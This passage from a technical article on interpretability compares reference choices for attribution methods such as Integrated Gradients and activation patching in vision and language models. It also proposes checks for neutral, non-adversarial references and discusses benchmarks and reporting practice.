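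| Gradient times input | −0.402 | −0.412 | 0.112 | 0.112 |
| IG | −0.954 | −1.96 | 0.251 | 0.445 |
| DIG | −1.222 | −1.69 | 0.310 | 0.384 |
| SIG | −1.993 | −2.02 | 0.466 | 0.473 |

Switching from padding to the mask token improved IG more than DIG's path did. With the mask token, plain IG had a better log-odds score than DIG in all nine combinations, and SIG had a better score than IG in eight. Gradient times input doesn't use a reference token, so its scores should be the same in both experiments. They are nearly the same except for BERT on IMDB, where its log-odds score changed from −0.654 to −0.291, which suggests that the test also changed. IG's score for BERT on IMDB still improved, from −0.577 to −1.58.

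These tests favour SIG because they remove words and measure the effect, which is almost how SIG defines importance. SIG is also slow. Explaining 2,000 IMDB reviews for BERT took about five days on one graphics processor. Reducing the number of steps helps, and on SST2, SIG with 10 steps scored better than IG with 250 steps, using about the same amount of computation.

### References for large language models

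Work on large language models in 2025 and 2026 hasn't settled on one reference. *GrAInS* (2025) uses IG to find influential tokens and gives a masked or all-zero embedding as an example of a reference. It found IG more reliable than the plain gradient or the gradient averaged over noisy inputs. *AxBench* (2025) applies IG to the model's internal representations, with the embedding of a single space as the reference. A space is a real token, but its input embedding may not resemble the representations in later layers.

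*LIG* (2026) compares the all-zero vector with a reference taken from the text. To explain the output at one position in an attention layer, it uses that position's input vector as the reference for every token. The token at that position then matches its reference, so its attribution is zero. *LIG* estimates this missing contribution separately, partly with the all-zero reference.

*Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) uses no reference. Its methods, called Scopes, measure how strongly a small change to each token's embedding could affect the prediction. One measures the effect on the score of a chosen next token, another on the whole distribution over next tokens, and a third on the model's confidence.

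They tested six models on two tasks by setting the embeddings of the top-ranked tokens to zero and measuring the fall in the correct token's log-probability. When LLaMA-3.2 3B had to predict the last word of a passage, IG scored −0.69, gradient times input −1.12 and the two best Scopes −1.17 (more negative is better). The best Scope significantly beat the best older method in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and task. IG scored best for Gemma-3 4B on translation.

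This comparison gives the Scopes a slight advantage, because it takes the best of three Scopes but the best of only two older gradient methods. The test also uses an all-zero replacement, although Liu and colleagues repeated it with padding tokens. A local gradient can rank tokens well, but it doesn't identify what the prediction is being compared with.

### Pairs of prompts

When researchers want to know which internal parts of a language model produce an answer, they often use a second prompt as the reference. The parts include attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLP layers, which process each token separately. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of "The Colosseum is in", which the model should complete with "Rome". The reference is "The Louvre is in", and the method works as follows:

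1. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite one part's activations with the saved ones.
3. Measure how far the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris".
4. Repeat for the other parts.

Suppose the logit for "Rome" minus the logit for "Paris" is 4 for the Colosseum prompt and −4 for the Louvre prompt. If overwriting one layer lowers the difference from 4 to −2, that layer produces 6/8, or 75%, of the change. This helps explain why the model predicts "Rome" rather than "Paris", but it leaves out what the two prompts share, such as being in English and asking for a location. As with IG, a part with the same activation in both runs gets no credit.

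Changing something else in the prompt changes the question:

| First prompt | Second prompt | What patching can locate |
|---|---|---|
| The Colosseum is in | The Louvre is in | Recognising the landmark and recalling its location |
| The Colosseum is in | Il Colosseo è dentro | The language of the prompt |
| The Colosseum is in the city of | The Colosseum is in the country of | Which fact about the landmark to recall |

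A paired prompt resembles a counterfactual from an image generator, but a person can write it without training a generative model. It is close to the original prompt and usually a natural sentence. Its output isn't neutral, since the model may be as confident about Paris as it was about Rome, but this suits a question about why the model gives one of those answers rather than the other.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, show how much the choice of pair matters. They used sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the next word should be "Mary". Earlier work had found three attention heads in GPT-2 that copy the right name into the answer. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" revealed at most one of these heads, but changing the first two names revealed all three with almost every method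 they tried.

The direction of patching matters too. Heimersheim and Nanda consider two parts that must both work for the model to answer correctly. Overwriting either part in the original run breaks the answer, but restoring only one in the other run doesn't repair it. If either part is enough on its own, restoring one repairs the answer, but overwriting only one doesn't break it. "Superb" and "wonderful" cause the same problem for SIG. In real models, backup heads can take over when another head stops working, which makes the original head look less important than it is.

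### Zeros, averages and resampled activations

When there is no suitable second prompt, researchers often replace an activation with zeros or an average. This has the same problem as a black or mean-colour image, because later layers may never have received such a value in training. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) notes that zeros are typically off the data unless training included randomly switching off layers. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for models that score text, offers zeros when there is no contrasting prompt but warns that they are off the data by construction.

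The choice of replacement value also affects what information is removed. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) explain that replacing an activation with its average, or with its value on another prompt, removes only what varies between prompts. If an activation is always 10 in English text, both replacements keep the 10, while zero removes it. Someone studying how a model recalls names would usually want to keep its general knowledge of English.

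An average can still be unrealistic. Suppose an activation is 1 or −1 equally often, and the next layer squares it. The real output is always 1, but the average activation is 0, so using the average changes the output to 0. Resampling replaces the activation with values from other prompts and averages the effects, much as expected gradients averages over real examples. In this example, it correctly shows no change in the output. But resampled activations can also form unrealistic combinations, because the rest of the model is still processing the original prompt.

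Zhang and Nanda compared paired prompts with another common choice, adding random noise to the embeddings of important words. They used 145 pairs of prompts to look for the layers of GPT-2 XL that recall facts. The noise produced a peak in the middle layers that was 2 to 5 times as high as the peak from paired prompts. A higher peak isn't necessarily more accurate, and paired prompts gave the sharper result on some arithmetic tasks in another model.

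The test with names gives more direct evidence that noise disrupts the model. On 500 ordinary prompts, the heads that copy the name gave the correct name 58% of their attention on average. With noise, they split their attention between the two names, giving them 26% and 21%. When Zhang and Nanda restored the activations of the heads that control these name-copying heads, they recovered 104% of the original difference between the names' logits with paired prompts, but only 49% with noise. They call this evidence tentative and recommend paired prompts whenever possible.

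Miller and colleagues found that the choice of replacement also affects tests of circuits, which are groups of model parts thought to produce a particular behaviour. A common test replaces everything outside the circuit and checks whether the model still gives the same answer. If the replacements are zeros, the circuit may also have to do the general language processing that averages would have preserved. Seven earlier studies that Miller and colleagues reviewed all used different test procedures, so their circuits' scores aren't directly comparable.

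### Adversarial references for text

These papers on text don't test whether the reference itself is adversarial, so they don't show how common adversarial references are. Enguehard mentions adversarial attacks only as a way to manipulate explanations.

Mask tokens and handwritten prompts are less likely to be adversarial, because nobody chose them by following the model's gradients. A reader can also see the difference between "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in".

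A gradient search through embeddings could easily have the same problem as a search through pixels. The base version of BERT represents a 20-token sentence with 15,360 numbers, and many tiny changes to them could add up to a neutral output while the token nearest to each embedding stays the same. Allowing only real tokens rules out these invisible changes, but the search could still choose a near-synonym that the model happens to react to strongly.

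## Testing a reference before relying on it

A user can test a reference produced by any method before trusting the heatmap. The first four checks examine the reference itself and don't need attributions. If the reference fails one of them, there is little point in computing attributions with it.

### Checking the reference

**Neutral output.** Run the network on the reference and compare the result with the neutral value $y_0$, which the user should have chosen in advance. The share of the evidence still present at the reference is

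$$\frac{|f(x') - y_0|}{|f(x) - y_0|}$$

If the photograph scores 5, the reference scores 1 and the neutral value is 0, the heatmap omits a fifth of the evidence. The test should measure the same quantity that the attributions explain, because a probability can be near zero while the logit is far from its neutral value. It should also cover the other classes, since the network may confidently classify a reference with a cat score of zero as a dog. If the reference is a sample of real data, the test should use the average output over the sample.

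**Distance to the data.** This test compares the reference's average distance to its ten nearest training examples with the same average for each of a few hundred examples held out from training. The reference is suspicious if it is farther from the training data than nearly all the held-out examples are.

Pixel distances can be misleading. If photographs vary around their mean with a total variance of $V$, the average squared distance between two random photographs is $2V$, but between a photograph and the mean image it is only $V$. So the mean image is typically about 29% closer to a photograph than another photograph is, although it doesn't resemble any image in the data. Blurred images can also seem too close, because they lack the fine detail that separates real photographs. It is safer to compare the internal activations of a second network, and to treat unusually short distances as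 well as long ones as a warning.

This check can't detect an adversarial near-copy, which is about as far from the training data as the photograph it copies.

To check a reference for adversarial patterns, we can add weak random noise to it 100 times and average the outputs, then do the same with the input being explained as a control. If the reference is neutral only within a tiny region, the noise pushes it out of that region and the object's score rises again.

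A reference can be unsafe even if its output is stable. In the earlier linear example with 150,528 weights, noise with a standard deviation of one grey level typically moves the score by only 0.015, so the near-copy stays neutral and passes the test.

A second, independently trained network can detect this case. If its weights have the same sizes as the first network's but unrelated signs, the near-copy typically changes its score by about 0.013, so the second network still recognises the object. Networks trained on the same data probably have more in common than that. If 60% of the signs agree, the near-copy lowers the second network's score by 1, a fifth of its effect on the first. The check is weaker when the networks are more similar, so it helps to use a second network with a different architecture or adversarial training.

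Comparing with a second network can also wrongly flag a reference as adversarial. If the explained network relies on a real feature that the second network ignores, removing that feature changes only the explained network's score.

Comparing the input, the reference and an amplified picture of their difference shows what changed. The reference should no longer show the object, and the difference should have a recognisable shape. Speckle over an object that is still visible is a sign of an adversarial reference. It is best to ask people who haven't seen the heatmap what the reference depicts.

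Few people can judge a brain scan or a loan application this way, so these need a domain expert. The expert should ask whether the reference could exist and whether it really lacks the evidence in question. A loan officer would notice an applicant whose tax doesn't match their income. Expert review is also the best protection against realistic adversarial references, such as an 8 that has lost its tail but is still an 8.

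### Checking the attributions

**Output along the path.** One test is to run the network on 50 or more points between the reference and the input, plot the explained output, and note the predicted class at each point. An output well above or below its values at both ends is a warning sign, as in the circle example, where it reached 1.25 on the way from 0 to 1. It is also a warning sign if the network predicts an unrelated class partway along the path. Neither proves that the attributions are wrong, but either is a good reason to try a different path.

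The plot also shows where the calculation needs more points. In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, the output rose quickly near the baseline and then hardly changed. Martino and Tschiatschek show an IG example in which most of the change in the prediction also occurred close to the baseline. In such cases, evenly spaced points may miss much of the stretch where the output changes most.

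**Completeness residual.** Compare the sum of the attributions $A_i$ with the difference in output that they should explain:

$$\frac{\big|\sum_i A_i - (f(x) - f(x'))\big|}{|f(x) - f(x')|}$$

If the residual is large, the calculation needs more points. Sturmfels and colleagues suggest comparing the residual with the output at the input, but comparing it with the difference between the outputs at the input and the reference is stricter. If those outputs are 5 and 4, a residual of 0.5 is 10% of the output but 50% of the difference that the attributions should explain.

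A small residual does not show that a reference is neutral. On VGG-19, for example, Martino and Tschiatschek found that limiting FRInGe's steps in pixel space cut the average residual from 26% to 1.4% but moved the predictions further from their targets.

**Spread across references.** This check repeats the calculation with several references that pass the earlier checks and reports the range of each important attribution. A feature whose attribution changes sign between references doesn't have a clear direction of influence. For $f = 3a + b - 2$ at (1, 1), the four earlier root points give attributions between 0 and 3 for $a$ and between −1 and 2 for $b$. If $a$ and $b$ are always equal in the data, only (0.5, 0.5) passes the second check, so the apparent uncertainty disappears.

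The references should all be used to answer the same question, because a heatmap for "why cat rather than dog?" ought to differ from one for "why cat rather than car?". Sarpong and Commey give similar advice for comparing attribution methods. They recommend first checking that both methods explain the same output, divide it among the same features, and use the same baseline and definition of a missing feature. They then recommend measuring each method's approximation error and counting only the differences that remain as real disagreement.

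### Where to set the thresholds

The table gives reasonable starting points.

| Check | Warning sign | Basis for the number |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral output | More than 5% of the evidence remains | Judgement |
| Distance to the data | Outside the middle 90% of held-out examples | Judgement |
| Noise | More than 20% of the lost score returns | Judgement |
| Second network | It keeps more than half its score for the object | Judgement |
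| What changed | Most reviewers still see the object | Judgement |
| Output along the path | It goes beyond either end by more than 10% of the difference | Judgement |
| Completeness residual | Above 5% | Published |
| Spread | The sign of an important feature changes | Judgement |

The 5% limit for the residual comes from Sundararajan and colleagues. It is a practical target for the calculation and doesn't guarantee a good explanation. Researchers have also published arguments for a neutral output, for closeness to the data and against adversarial references, but they don't determine exact cut-offs. A user should adjust the other cut-offs by running the checks on references known to be good or bad, such as a real photograph without the object and an image produced by an adversarial attack.

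### An invented example

Suppose a network gives a photograph of a lighthouse a lighthouse score of 8.0 (all numbers here are invented). That score averages 0 on photographs without a lighthouse, so the user chooses 0 as the neutral value. Reference A comes from an unrestricted gradient search, and reference B from an infilling model that replaces the lighthouse with sky and rocks.

| Invented result | Photograph | Reference A | Reference B |
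|---|---|---|---|
| Score from the explained network | 8.0 | 0.02 | 0.3 |
| Distance to the training data, as a percentile of held-out photographs | 52 | 52 | 64 |
| Average score after adding weak noise | 7.9 | 5.9 | 0.4 |
| Score from a second network | 7.5 | 7.2 | 0.5 |
| Length of the change, relative to the photograph | – | 0.3% | 24% |
| Reviewers who see a lighthouse | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

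Both references pass the neutrality check, and A does better than B, so a user who checked only the output would have preferred A. A also passes the distance check, because it has the same neighbours as the photograph. But A is adversarial. Adding weak noise to it restores 74% of the lighthouse score, and the second network's lighthouse score for A is still 96% of its score for the photograph. The change from the photograph to A is about as small as the changes DeepFool made to ImageNet photographs, and every reviewer still sees the lighthouse.

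Reference B passes all four checks. Along the path from B to the photograph, the score rises steadily from 0.3 to 8.0. The attributions add up to 7.6 instead of 7.7, a residual of 1.3%. The user then has the infilling model produce three more versions. Across all four versions, the lamp room gets between 41% and 52% of the total, while the rocks at the base get between −0.4 and 0.3 points. The user can therefore report that the lamp room raised the score, but should not claim that the rocks did.

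### Why removal tests can't settle the choice

Standard tests of heatmaps require their own choice of reference, which complicates the simpler approach of computing a heatmap with each reference and keeping the one that scores best. *Pixel-flipping*, for example, replaces the features one by one, from most to least relevant, and records the output each time. According to *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (2025), each removed feature gets a "placeholder value", which acts as the reference, and a smaller area under the resulting curve counts as a better explanation. Deletion tests work the same way, while insertion tests start from the placeholders and restore the features.

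The first linear example shows why this makes the test circular. For $f = 3a + b - 2$ at (1, 1), the output is 2. The reference (0, 2) ranks $a$ first, while (1, −1) ranks $b$ first. The table shows the output after replacing only the top-ranked feature, so a lower output is better.

| Reference used for the ranking | Placeholders from (0, 2) | Placeholders from (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 2) | −1 | 2 |
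| (1, −1) | 3 | 0 |

Each reference scores best when the test uses its own values as placeholders, and this holds for every linear function. Replacing feature $i$ with the placeholder $r_i$ lowers the output by $w_i(x_i - r_i)$, which is the feature's attribution with $r$ as the reference. Removing the features with the largest attributions first therefore lowers the output as fast as possible, so no other reference can do better.

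The same bias seems to affect deep networks, although they don't follow this rule exactly. Martino and Tschiatschek acknowledge that their blur-based tests may have favoured BlurIG. Sturmfels and colleagues ask whether a noise baseline would likewise do better if noise replaced the removed pixels.

Removing pixels also creates unnatural images. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) describes this as one of pixel-flipping's most serious flaws and demonstrates it on ImageNet photographs, replacing pixels with zeros and with random noise. The score can fall because the image has lost information or because isolated replaced pixels disrupt the network's output. To study the two effects, the paper uses an attribution method to select a set of pixels, then masks a random part of that set, which makes the comparison with purely random masking fairer.

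The clearest warning comes from a pixel-flipping test that Samek and colleagues ran on VGG-16 and ResNet-50. They filled in the removed pixels from their surroundings to avoid visible artefacts. When they removed pixels in the order IG ranked them, the score at first fell much faster than with LRP or occlusion (which covers one patch of the image at a time), then levelled off. In a photograph of a Greater Swiss Mountain dog, removing IG's top 10% of pixels eliminated most of the score, but the dog looked almost intact. Samek and colleagues conclude that removing the pixels IG ranked highest had in effect created an adversarial example.

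IG had found the pixels to which the network was most sensitive, but not the whole pattern that makes the picture a dog. By the usual standard, such a steep fall in the score still counts as a success. Samek and colleagues show this with only one photograph, so it isn't clear how often it happens. Their version of IG started from random points near zero, not from an adversarial reference, so even an ordinary reference can lead to this result. A user who chooses references by how quickly the score falls may therefore select for adversarial patterns.

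Retraining avoids part of the problem. Hooker and colleagues proposed removing the top-ranked features from the training and test data, training a new network, and measuring how much accuracy drops. The new network was trained on altered images, so they are familiar to it. But Sturmfels and colleagues point out that this test can give misleading results when features are correlated. If a network uses only one of two nearly identical features, a correct heatmap highlights that feature. Removing it barely lowers the new network's accuracy, because the new network can learn to use the other one, so the correct heatmap scores badly. The test also requires many rounds of training and evaluates networks other than the one the user wants to explain.

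Another common test replaces the network's weights with random ones and checks that the heatmap changes. This can catch a method that ignores the network, but a bad reference can still pass. For a linear score, the heatmap from the nearest root consists of the squared weights, so it changes when the weights do, even though the reference is adversarial.

Sarpong and Commey report that Tomsett and colleagues found only weak correlations between several popular measures of this kind. Combining several measures is therefore better than relying on one, but measures that use the same placeholder share the same bias.

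### Benchmarks with known answers

A benchmark with known answers avoids placeholders. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) uses 10,000 computer-generated pictures, each containing 3 to 10 simple objects. A network answers questions about them, such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" The program that drew the picture records which pixels belong to the sphere, and a good heatmap should highlight those pixels.

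The benchmark has two scores, both between 0 and 1. Mass accuracy is the share of the total attribution that falls on the target object, after converting all attributions to positive values. Rank accuracy is the share of the top K pixels that fall on the object, where pixels are ranked by attribution and K is the number of pixels in the object. If the object is a sphere covering 500 pixels and 350 of the top 500 pixels fall on it, the rank accuracy is 0.7.

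CLEVR-XAI tests IG with three baselines: all zeros, the mean image, and the mean value of each colour channel. It tunes every method against the known answers and reports the best-performing version. It also tries ten ways of combining the colour channels and keeps the best. The score for IG is therefore a best case, since nobody explaining a real prediction can use the answer to choose the baseline. This score doesn't show how much worse the other two baselines would do.

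The choice of reference can make a large difference. On Zhuo and Ge's wafer maps, a constructed reference agreed with experts' markings considerably better than a black baseline did. A benchmark score for IG is therefore hard to interpret unless the baseline is reported with it.

Even a benchmark with known correct regions depends on assumptions. In CLEVR-XAI, one object is enough to answer each of the 39,761 simple questions. The 100,000 complex questions are harder to score. For example, answering "How many objects are left of the grey cube?" involves finding the cube and counting the objects to its left. The benchmark offers several definitions of the correct region, from only the uniquely identified objects to every object involved in any step of the reasoning. All of these definitions are based on how a person or program would solve the task, but a network may have learned a shortcut.

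Planting a shortcut deals with this problem better. Sturmfels and colleagues confirmed that the network relied on the corner patch by removing it from their altered test digits. A simple edge detector's heatmaps looked more sensible to people but missed the patch, while expected gradients highlighted it. Sarpong and Commey describe a similar protocol for text, in which Bastings and colleagues insert known shortcut words, verify that the trained model uses them, and check whether the attributions rank them near the top.

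Users can run this kind of test on their own data by planting a shortcut that resembles the features they care about, training a copy of the network, and checking which references reveal the shortcut. The shortcut should vary in brightness or position, because a black patch would unfairly penalise a black reference and a bright patch would favour it. A good result on the copy is useful evidence, but the deployed network may respond differently to the same reference, so the earlier checks are still necessary.

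### Reporting the reference

Once a reference has passed its tests, researchers should report it with the explanation. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions. The table shows the items with their illustrative example, which uses IG to explain an image classifier.

| Item | What to report | Illustrative example |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | The model and the output explained | ResNet-50, logit of the predicted class |
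| R2 | The features and how the heatmap displays them | Single pixels |
| R3 | The baseline or reference distribution | The input, blurred with a width of 30 pixels |
| R4 | The meaning of a missing feature | Its value in the baseline |
| R5 | The path or sampling strategy | Straight line with 200 steps |
| R6 | The mathematical properties that hold | Completeness, linearity, symmetry and others |
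| R7 | The approximation error and any randomness | Below 1%, compared with 2,000 steps |
| R8 | Whether the heatmap depends on the model or its training data | It changes when the weights are random |
| R9 | A measure of faithfulness and one of stability | Insertion score of 0.74, maximum sensitivity of 0.18 |
| R10 | The known problems that may apply | Vanishing gradients and unrealistic images along the path |

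Sarpong and Commey offer the checklist as a proposal, not an agreed standard. Even so, it would prevent many misunderstandings, because a reader who knows the baseline and the explained output can at least tell what the heatmap measures.

The checklist covers which baseline a study used but not whether it was a good one. The example doesn't include the network's output for the blurred photograph, so a reader can't tell how much evidence the heatmap leaves out. It also includes an insertion score but not what filled in the missing pixels. If a blurred image filled them in, the test may favour the blurred baseline. Sarpong and Commey recommend blurred or mean images over black ones and cite an article by Sturmfels and colleagues, but that article doesn't identify a best baseline.

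Sarpong and Commey argue that an explanation's dependence on its baseline is a fault only if the researcher hides the baseline or presents the result as the one correct answer. This is too lenient, because a study could use an adversarial near-copy, describe it accurately and still complete all ten items. Item R3 should therefore also include the network's output for the reference, the results of the noise and second-network checks, and a picture of the reference next to the heatmap. The spread across other acceptable references would fit under R7.
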